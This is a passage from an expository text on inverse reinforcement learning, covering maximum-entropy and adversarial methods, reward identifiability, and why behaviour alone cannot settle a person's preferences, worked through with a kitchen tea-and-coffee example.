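Many policies can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's loop has no principled way to choose among them. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with maximum entropy, the most random policy that still matches the expert's counts. In 2010 they revised the method to count only the randomness in the person's choices, not the luck in their outcomes. Solving the revised problem gives noisy rationality again. The person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with the bonus for randomness described earlier, and her reward is a weighted sum of features.

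The same weights also make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which to adjust them, has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

If the person passes through the kitchen more often than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on kitchens.

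In each round, the algorithm first makes a backward pass through the planning problem to compute the value of each action, and derives the policy from those values. It then makes a forward pass to compute how often that policy would visit each state, which gives the expected counts. Finally, it moves the weights a small distance along the gradient.

In the kitchen, suppose the friend steps towards the kettle 73 times out of 100, and let θ be how much more a step that way is worth to her. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.23. With a step size of 4, θ moves to 0.92 and the prediction to 71.5%. The next update takes θ to 0.98 and the prediction to 72.7%. The process settles just below 1, where the prediction matches the observation. (If she had gone to the kettle all 100 times, θ would grow forever, so in practice programmers stop early or penalise large weights.)

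A reward of 0 is no longer a problem under this model, because it predicts that the person acts at random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against the common claim that a constant reward can explain any behaviour. The friend has about a 4.4% chance of taking ten steps in a row towards the kettle if she wants tea, and a 0.1% chance if she wants nothing in particular.

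Rawat and Rust see another advantage of the maximum-entropy model in that it avoids the Bayesian model's bias towards paths with fewer branches. Suppose two equally good ways lead to the kettle, one left of the table and one right, and the right-hand way later splits into two equally good paths. The Bayesian model gives the left path a probability of 50% and each path on the right 25%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each of the three a third. It's not obvious that this makes the maximum-entropy model better at predicting people. The route experiment by Bobu and colleagues is evidence against it, since far fewer people chose the side with three similar routes than the Boltzmann formula predicted.

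In an early application, Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how the drivers weigh features such as road type and number of lanes. Rawat and Rust report that the model predicted routes that were not in its training data with nearly 80% accuracy. The original algorithm needs a known transition rule and a list of all the states. A road map provides both, but neither is available for most tasks outside a road network.

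### The cost of planning

Each of these methods except the 2000 algorithm, which takes the policy as given, must solve planning problems repeatedly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves one per round, maximum-entropy IRL one per update of the weights, and a simple Bayesian sampler one for every reward function it evaluates.

A kitchen with six objects that can each be in ten places has a million states. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With five actions, that is five trillion operations, and the method needs many sweeps. A program can avoid most of this work by skipping transitions that never happen, but a seventh object still multiplies the number of states by ten.

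One way to reduce computation is to reuse the last solution. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and keeps the best policy for its current position. At each step, it checks whether any action would do better than that policy under the new reward function. This check takes little computation because the values are linear in the rewards when the policy is fixed. Usually the policy is still optimal or needs only a small change. The sampler then accepts or rejects the new reward function according to how probable it is compared with the old one.

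Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof caps every reward at a level that shrinks as the number of states grows. Because β and the rewards matter only as a product, tiny rewards with a fixed β describe a person who chooses almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir say the cap is no real restriction, since one can rescale the rewards afterwards, but the proof offers little reassurance about PolicyWalk's speed when the person is competent and there are many states.

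Another option is to plan less thoroughly. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) approximates the reward function only around the demonstrated path, which avoids computing a full policy. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) represents the reward function with a neural network, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. It improves the policy for only a few iterations before each reward update. Because the half-trained policy visits the wrong states, the method gives more weight to the samples that a fully trained policy would have produced more often.

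In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of the planning. The records already show what the person does in each state, so an analyst can estimate her policy directly from the data and then work out what each action leads to under that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the analyst solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once at the start and can then try any number of different weights without further planning. But the estimated policy is unreliable in states the person rarely visited, and the errors carry over into the weights.

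A helper in the kitchen also needs an answer while the friend is still walking. The usual solution is to replace the infinite space of reward functions with a short list of goals, as Baker and colleagues did in their maze experiments. With a dozen possible dishes, the helper can solve a dozen planning problems in advance and store the values. Each step the friend takes then requires only twelve look-ups and twelve multiplications. However, the helper cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list. If the friend wants a glass of water and the sink is next to the kettle, each step she takes toward the sink makes the helper more confident that she wants tea. The stored values also go out of date when someone moves the kettle.

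ToMnet, a 2018 system mentioned by Rawat and Rust, removes the planning altogether. It trains a network on the behaviour of many agents so that it can predict what a new agent will do from a small amount of data. It does not produce an explicit reward function, so a helper could use it to anticipate what the friend will do but not to find a better way of getting what she wants.

### What researchers use now

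The algorithms from 2000 to 2010 are now used mainly as starting points for newer methods. Most of the newer methods in Rawat and Rust's survey keep the maximum-entropy model of the person, but use neural networks instead of hand-picked features, and recorded or simulated experience instead of exact planning.

One family is adversarial. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the person's states and actions from the machine's, and the machine learns to fool it. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, with a neural network as the classifier. In its first form, generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), it copies behaviour without recovering a reward function that works elsewhere. Adversarial IRL, from 2018, adds a structure to the discriminator's score that is meant to isolate one:

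score = g(s, a) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the estimated reward, and h measures how promising a state is given what can follow from it.

Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang applied adversarial IRL in 2026 to people who read serialised fiction online, with the text of the chapters as the state. A reader who pays for the next episode may be enjoying the story now or hoping that it improves, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for quitting to zero and measured the other rewards relative to it. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to its training data.

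A second family of methods works directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the transition rule. In 2025 Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combined Hotz and Miller's method with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that updates the value of each state from the states that follow it. In the same year Kang and colleagues introduced GLADIUS, which trains one network for the value of each action and another for the value expected afterwards, and computes the reward from the difference between the two. They prove that its error shrinks towards zero with more data and training, provided the networks can represent the true values and the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. These methods assume that people know how likely each outcome is. If the friend wrongly believes that the kettle is broken and so doesn't make tea, the estimated reward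 will wrongly indicate that she dislikes tea.

Exact planning is also getting faster. Rawat and Rust cite 2026 work in which Oğuz and Bray rewrite the planning equations and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold in economic models.

### Carrying a reward function to a new situation

Suppose someone moves the kettle from the left of the kitchen to the right. A clone of the friend keeps stepping left. A machine that has learned the friend's reward function, in which a step towards tea is worth 1 more than a step away, steps right and predicts that the friend will now do the same 73% of the time.

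This works because a policy depends on both the person's preferences and the layout of the kitchen, while a reward function, if the machine has recovered it properly, depends only on the preferences. Ramachandran and Amir also argue that a reward function is more compact. In the kitchen with a million states, a policy needs a line for each state, but a preference for tea over coffee takes two numbers. With fewer numbers to learn, the machine needs fewer examples, and it can use examples from one part of the kitchen to decide what to do in another.

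But a learned reward function can have the layout of the kitchen built into it. In the simplest example, from Rawat and Rust, each action's reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the friend, stepping left gets −0.31 and stepping right gets −1.31. The gap is 1, so under the noisy-rationality formula this reward function reproduces her behaviour exactly. But a machine using it still steps left after the kettle has moved, as the clone does.

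Ordinary adversarial imitation has a milder version of this fault. The friend spends a lot of time at the left-hand counter, so the discriminator learns to give standing there a high score, although she only went there for the kettle. In adversarial IRL, h is supposed to account for the value of being at the left-hand counter as a step towards tea, leaving g to represent the reward for the tea itself. This is why the method still worked in the ant experiment when legs were disabled, while the imitation method failed. However, the proof that g recovers the true reward (up to a constant) requires that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state. If people also care about which actions they take to reach a state, changes in g and h can offset each other, and the split between them may be wrong.

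The new situation can also contain states that the person never visited. Kang and colleagues show that methods which match the expert's pattern of visits leave the values in such states undetermined. If the friend never went near the oven, the network's reward for touching it is an arbitrary result of training. A machine that copies her would tend to avoid the oven, but one that plans with the learned reward function may go straight to it if that reward is high.

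Rawat and Rust point out that even a correct reward function needs a good model of the new surroundings. Many reward functions also fit the same behaviour, and the choice among them can decide what the machine does when something changes. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose using the average of all the reward functions that fit, so that the machine's behaviour in a new place does not depend on which one an algorithm happened to return.

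## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

A helper could watch a person for years and still be unsure what she wants. Even if the helper knows her planner, meaning exactly how she turns wants into actions, several reward functions may lead to the same actions. If the helper doesn't know her planner, it has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour, and any reward function can then be made to fit by choosing a suitable planner.

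### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

If the helper knows that the friend follows the noisy-rationality formula, and knows her β, the scale of her rewards is no longer ambiguous. Adding a constant to every reward still does not change what she does, unless she can choose when to finish. In that case, a bonus for every minute would give her a reason to take longer.

Andrew Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

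γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains a state's potential when she enters the state and loses it when she leaves. Over the whole task these extra terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which does not depend on what she does.

In the kitchen example, the friend starts in the middle, with the kettle on the left counter and the coffee machine on the right. Steps carry no penalty, tea is worth 2, coffee is worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 1. The left counter has a potential of 5, and everything else has a potential of 0.

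| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step to the left counter | 0 | 5 |
| Make tea there | 2 | −3 |
| Step to the right counter | 0 | 0 |
| Make coffee there | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going left | 2 | 2 |
| Total for going right | 1 | 1 |

Going left is worth 1 more in both columns, so at β = 1 she goes left 73% of the time. But under the shaped rewards, she loves standing at the left counter and dislikes tea.

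The difference matters when someone swaps the kettle and the coffee machine. Under the true rewards, the friend now goes right 73% of the time. A machine that has learned rewards of 5 for the left counter, −3 for tea and 1 for coffee calculates a total of 6 on the left and −3 on the right, so it predicts that she will almost always go left.

The machine's mistake is to attach the −5 to the tea. If it had attached the −5 to leaving the left counter, whatever the friend made there, it would have predicted her behaviour correctly in both kitchens. Ng and colleagues showed that a potential handled in this way leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. But in the old kitchen the friend always made tea before she left that counter, so her behaviour there couldn't show whether the −5 belonged to the tea or to leaving the counter.

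Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit a noisily rational person whose policy the observer knows completely. They use the version of the model with a bonus for randomness. Choose any number v(s) for how good it is for her to be in each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and her policy:

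r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

A kitchen with a million states and five actions has five million rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only four million independent numbers, which leaves one million free. Setting every v to 0 gives the logarithmic reward function from the previous section, under which the friend never needs to look beyond her next step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the rewards in states the person never reaches are also free.

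### Watching the same person in several settings

If the helper can watch the friend after the swap, it will see her go right most of the time and can discard the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that a person's policies in two environments are usually enough to determine her reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward function is the same in both and the environments differ sufficiently in their transition rules or discount factors. In the million-state kitchen, the two policies give five million equations for two million unknown values of v.

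The method fails if each environment has a potential that turns the true reward function into the same false one, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Repainting the kitchen, for example, doesn't help, because the same potential works before and after. If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards.

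An observer can also tell the true rewards from the shaped ones by watching the friend under a deadline instead of in a second kitchen. Suppose she has to leave after one more step, so she has no time to make a drink. Under the true rewards, neither step is worth anything, so she goes left half the time. Under the shaped rewards, stepping left is still worth 5, so she goes left 99% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine someone's reward function up to a constant by watching her approach a deadline. The observer has to know what the final situation is worth to her, and her rewards must not change with time. She must also be able to reach every state, and her possible plans must differ enough in how long they keep her in each one.

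### What economists assume instead

Economists can rarely change people's circumstances to see how they respond, so they add assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, they often treat the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs about what follows from each action match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. They also need either a reward function of known form with few parameters, such as a weighted sum of price and travel time, or an anchor action in every state, meaning an action whose reward the analyst already knows. In the million-state kitchen, one anchor per state supplies the million missing numbers. In the study of serialised fiction, quitting was such an anchor, with a reward of zero.

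Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the analyst assumes that walking out of the kitchen has a reward of 0 from anywhere, but the door by the left counter sticks, so leaving that way has a reward of −1 for the friend. The analyst's model then gives tea a reward of 3 rather than 2, gives the step to the left counter −1 rather than 0, and reproduces her behaviour exactly. If someone moves the kettle to the right, the model's reward for tea is still 3, but the −1 for stepping left no longer applies, so the model overestimates how often she will go for tea.

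Some predictions are the same whichever reward function the analyst picks. If a better brand makes tea worth 1 more to the friend, the analyst will predict that she goes left 88% of the time using either the true or the shaped rewards. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 on which questions an analyst can answer without knowing the true rewards.

### When the planner is unknown too

All these methods take the planner as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R, which fits a policy π if p(R) = π. To make inference as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every situation.

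For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Three pairs are especially important for the rest of the argument.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would conclude |
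|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

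All three predict the friend's behaviour perfectly. A helper who believed the first would make sure the second pancake burned every morning, and one who believed the third would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do. Regret is the reward lost by not acting on the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. If the friend could lose at most 10 units of reward, no policy can guarantee that she loses less than 5. This is because a reward function and its exact opposite both fit her behaviour, and a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

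### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A helper could likewise look for the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

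1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra lines of code. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Take the true pair, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but every preference is now the opposite of the true one.
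4. The true pair is probably more complex than the pairs in the table, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which the few operations involved are short. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would have to include the size of the effect for each product.

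The examples make the conjecture plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The third step alone shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a friend who wants tea from one who hates tea and always chooses wrongly. If the conjecture is also true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them. It also wouldn't exclude the reversed pair described in the third step, since reversing signs adds almost no complexity to either half. Someone could design a programming language in which the true pair has a very short description, but they would need to know the true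 pair first.

### Why more data does not help

Moving the kettle and watching what the person does helps reveal what they want only if the observer knows how the person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible kitchen, so more watching would add no information.

A real helper has seen only some situations, so more data can help it distinguish a want from a habit. If it believes that the friend wants tea, it can predict that she will go to the kettle when the kettle is moved across the room. If it believes that she follows a fixed routine, it can't predict what she will do and can only add her response to the routine afterwards. Seeing her go to the kettle is therefore evidence that she wants tea and doesn't just have a habit. But it is equally good evidence for the reversed pair, in which she hates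 tea and always plans for the opposite of what she wants, because she would then also go to the kettle in any kitchen.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to detect manipulation. Suppose an advert leads the friend to buy a juicer. She may have chosen sensibly because she now wants one, or the advert may have got her to act against what she wants. Her purchase fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that shows people manipulative adverts could naively infer from the sales that people like the products.

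### The model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on the Alignment Forum. He considers goal inference wide open even in an "easy" version, where the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

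He argues that to do better than the friend, a machine must copy some of her behaviour and leave out the rest, and that only a model of her mistakes can show which parts to leave out. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". AI systems usually learn by making their predictions more accurate, but this does not separate her mistakes from her preferences. If the friend burns the second pancake every morning, the theory that she is careless and the theory that she likes it dark both predict another burnt pancake tomorrow.

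Christiano also doubts that a neat model of human mistakes exists. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. If the brain optimises any one thing, he thinks the most likely candidate is reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same objection to theories that explain biases as sensible uses of limited thinking in the environment where humans evolved.

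Christiano accepts that preference inference works in narrow tasks, where people choose fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The large applications described earlier, to taxi routes in Pittsburgh and trips on Google Maps, both involve driving, so they do little to show that the approach would work for designing a city.

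### Assuming that people sometimes choose well

People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and which choices are reasonable. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be.

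Noisy rationality is a normative assumption. With β above 0, it excludes both the indifferent and the anti-rational planner. The ambiguity about constants and shaping remains, but the helper can reduce it by watching the friend in other settings. However, a helper who assumes noisy rationality will mistake any error the friend keeps repeating for a preference. The next section covers how much harm this does.

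A weaker assumption is that people choose well in some situations, such as when the choice is familiar and they have time to think. The helper can learn the reward function from those situations and treat departures from it elsewhere as mistakes. Suppose the friend makes tea on nine out of ten unhurried mornings, but coffee on six out of ten hurried ones. If she chooses well when she has time and always wants the same thing, she wants tea, and the helper should make tea even when she is in a hurry. But perhaps she needs the caffeine on hurried mornings, in which case the helper should make coffee. Both explanations fit what the helper has seen, and watching more mornings of the same kind won't show which is right.

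### Asking, psychology and looking inside

Asking her is often the best thing the helper can do, but speech is also behaviour, and Christiano's table of what a person would do includes what she would say. A friend who hates tea and plans for the opposite of what she wants would also say that she wants tea. So the helper has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly.

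That assumption is modest for a choice of drinks but less safe for larger questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and other research showing that people overlook their own biases.

Psychology experiments can also help. If they showed that hurried people grab whatever is nearest, the helper would have a reason to treat the coffee as a slip. But psychologists need a standard of good choice to call a choice a slip, and people disagree about the standards. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

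We could also examine how the person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

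If Alice were a computer program, her code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. But someone reading the code would need to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning does represent that, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observers could learn more about a human Alice by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards. However, interpreting those hands already requires many normative assumptions.

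### Limits on how badly people choose

An observer could instead accept a set of possible reward functions, as Kim and colleagues do with their declared limits on each person's shortfall. A strict enough limit excludes the anti-rational pair, because someone who always takes the worst action falls as far short as possible. It doesn't exclude the other two pairs in the table, because nobody can fall short if every reward is 0, and a person whose reward is for exactly what she does never falls short.

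Kim and colleagues avoid reward functions that value everything equally by choosing the one that most favours the observed people over a poor baseline, such as someone acting at random. This adds the assumption that the people do better than the baseline. A function that rewards exactly what a person did can still fit the behaviour and favour that person over the baseline.

The data can be informative even if nobody in it chooses well overall. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, travellers crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that led to other squares, and each traveller knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward function. This error dropped from 0.389 with data from one traveller to 0.043 with data from all 20. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward function to the pooled data stayed at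 about 0.55, because at any given portal, most of the behaviour came from travellers who didn't know about it.

A similar pattern appeared with a language model that learned from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

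These are good results for people who each know a different part of a task, but the demonstrators were simulated and the researchers knew the right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that, when the limits are unknown, researchers start with loose ones and tighten them while checking performance on validation data. Someone still has to know what counts as good performance on those data. The limits can't come from behaviour alone, because how far a person falls short depends on what she wanted.

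## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred preferences

In the tea-and-coffee example, a friend with a β of 1 steps towards the drink she wants 73% of the time. If the helper assumes a β of 5, it will be 99.3% sure that she wants tea after she takes one step towards the kettle. But it will be wrong 27% of the time, because that is how often she steps towards the other drink.

The overconfidence does harm when the helper could have hedged. In the earlier example, where the right drink was worth 10, a helper with the correct β made both drinks for a certain 8, because tea alone was worth only 7.3 on average. A helper that assumes a β of 5 calculates that tea alone is worth 9.9, so it makes only tea and gets 7.3 on average. If the helper always made just the more probable drink, the overconfidence would do no harm, because the helper would choose tea with either value of β.

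Researchers often score a belief by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth. A perfect belief scores 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A helper that never looks at the friend and stays at 50% scores 0.69. After watching one step, a helper with the correct β of 1 averages 0.58, while one that assumes a β of 5 averages 1.35, which is worse than not looking. A helper that assumes a β of 0.2, which is wrong by the same factor in the other direction, averages 0.65.

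Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations. Their simulated people moved around grid worlds, choosing actions according to the noisy-rationality formula, and the program considered 1,000 possible reward functions. When people were much noisier than the program's default β of 1 implied, acting on its conclusions lost far more reward than when it used a β fitted to calibration data. The fitted β worked about as well as the true value. When people were less noisy than the default implied, using the default lost little reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

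They explain this by how improbable the formula makes slips when β is high. If the friend wants tea, a step away from the kettle has a probability of 27% at β = 1, 0.7% at β = 5 and 0.005% at β = 10. At a high β, one slip therefore nearly rules out the true reward function. Their claim that a low guess for β does no harm with a perfect chooser is too strong. They argue that the true reward function then makes her choices as probable as possible whatever β the program assumes, but their proof leaves out the formula's denominator. If the friend prefers tea by 1 and always chooses it, a reward function that prefers tea by 10 makes her choices even more probable.

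Underestimating β can also do harm when the machine decides what to ask. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both tended to ask for the wrong kind of feedback, and the correct values mattered especially for choosing questions. Even when people had the same β for both, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A noisy person with many options will often pick an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can leave those options out.

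### Biases in place of noise

So far the friend's errors have been random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied systematic biases, which push a person's choices in the same direction each time. They simulated the people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person and doesn't know a real person's true reward function, so couldn't check the inferred one against it.

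They began with the Bellman update, a calculation that a perfect planner repeats until it knows how much each state is worth:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

The sum is the estimated value of an action, and the planner keeps the highest value across actions. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of this update.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
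| Noisy choice | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Each transition probability is raised to a power n; a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less likely |
| Loss aversion | A logarithm shrinks large rewards and losses, and losses count c times as much |
| Extremal | The best moment counts, not the total |
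| Myopic discounting | The discount factor γ is too low |
| Short horizon | Nothing more than h steps ahead counts |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value drops steeply over the near future and slowly after that |

The main test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person took up to 30 actions, and the program updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference.

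When the program treated everyone as noisily rational with a β of 10, it did far worse at inferring preferences than when it used the correct model of each bias. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Whether the program used the right model mattered much more than which bias the person had.

One example uses a slippery 5-by-5 grid with holes and two rewards. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearer reward is worth almost as much to her as the farther one, since otherwise she would have made the longer trip.

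The program could avoid such errors even with an imperfect model of the person. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it did much better in many cases than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it assumed the wrong one of the two kinds of short-sightedness, using a low discount factor for someone who ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon, or the reverse.

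### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues also compared how well the program learned from biased people and from perfectly rational people when it modelled both correctly. Given enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the program inferred the reward function more accurately than it did from the rational people. Chan and colleagues had expected the rational people to be easier to learn from. Moderate optimists were the most informative. The comparison somewhat favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and many other strengths made inference worse.

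The slippery grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the farther reward is worth 4 and the nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person goes to the farther one in both cases, so watching her doesn't reveal what the nearer one is worth. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so watching her does reveal its worth.

Random mistakes can be informative in the same way, as the labellers' errors show how far apart two answers are. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward parameters, while a noisily rational person's policy determines them completely. For example, a rational friend who prefers tea makes it every time, however slight her preference, while a noisily rational friend makes it more often the stronger her preference is.

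Chan and colleagues found the effect again in a driving simulator. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are moving more slowly than she would like. How much she cares about speed is set to one of four levels, and she plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The program is given the number of steps and tries to infer how much she cares about speed.

| Planning horizon | Information gained |
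|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The information gained is the drop in log loss compared with the prior, and its maximum is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed, so her driving gives almost no information about that preference. If she plans fewer steps ahead, she merges when she cares little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake when she cares a lot. A gain of 0.696 is about what the program would get from a yes-or-no answer that splits the four possibilities evenly.

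A standard IRL algorithm showed a similar pattern. The similarity between the true and inferred reward weights, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.999 at a horizon of 3 to 0.350 at a horizon of 7. However, the researchers started the algorithm's search at the true weights, so these figures don't show how well it would work for someone who doesn't know them.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. This might work in a simulator, but it could be dangerous in a real car, because the most informative driver here went off the road. They also acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model of someone's bias to learn more from their biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. An approximate model mostly limits the errors in the inferred preferences.

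### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues view noisy rationality more favourably. They gave simulated people three of the same biases (myopic discounting, the extremal bias, and optimism or pessimism) and added noise with a β of 1. They compared a program that assumed noisy rationality with β = 1, one that fitted β to calibration data, and one that was given the exact bias.

Fitting β reduced the lost reward for the myopic and extremal people, but the loss was often still much larger than when the bias was known. For optimists and pessimists, fitting β did no better than the default.

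Looking for the reason, the researchers found that the best-fitting β for myopic people was about the same whatever their reward function, so a value from the calibration task still suited the real task. For optimists, it varied with the reward function. When optimism or pessimism was strong, the noisy-rationality formula didn't reproduce the behaviour well under any reward function. It closely fitted the behaviour of extremely myopic people, but about equally well under every candidate reward function, so the program couldn't tell which was theirs.

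A kitchen example shows what a fitted β can and can't do. Suppose the coffee machine is by the door, and the friend tends to use it even when she wants tea. She makes coffee nine times out of ten when she wants coffee, but makes tea only four times out of ten when she wants tea. Someone calibrates β by telling her to want tea half the time and coffee the other half. She makes the right drink 65% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 0.62 if the right drink is worth 1 more than the other.

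The helper then watches her for ten mornings on which she wants tea. She makes tea four times and coffee six times. Starting from even odds, the helper reaches very different conclusions depending on its model:

| What the helper assumes | Probability that she wants tea |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 10 | about 1 in 500 million |
| Noisy rationality, β = 1 | 12% |
| Noisy rationality, β fitted at 0.62 | 22% |
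| A lean towards coffee, but weaker than the real one | 70% |
| The correct lean towards coffee | 96% |

(The weaker lean has her making tea half the time when she wants it and a fifth of the time when she doesn't.)

Fitting β makes the helper less certain of the wrong answer but doesn't correct it. With more data, the helper becomes more confident in its mistake. After a hundred mornings with the same proportions of choices, the helper with the fitted β wrongly assigns more than 99.999% probability to her wanting coffee. A helper that models the direction of her bias correctly gets the right answer even if it underestimates the bias, which fits what Chan and colleagues found about having the right type of bias with the wrong strength.

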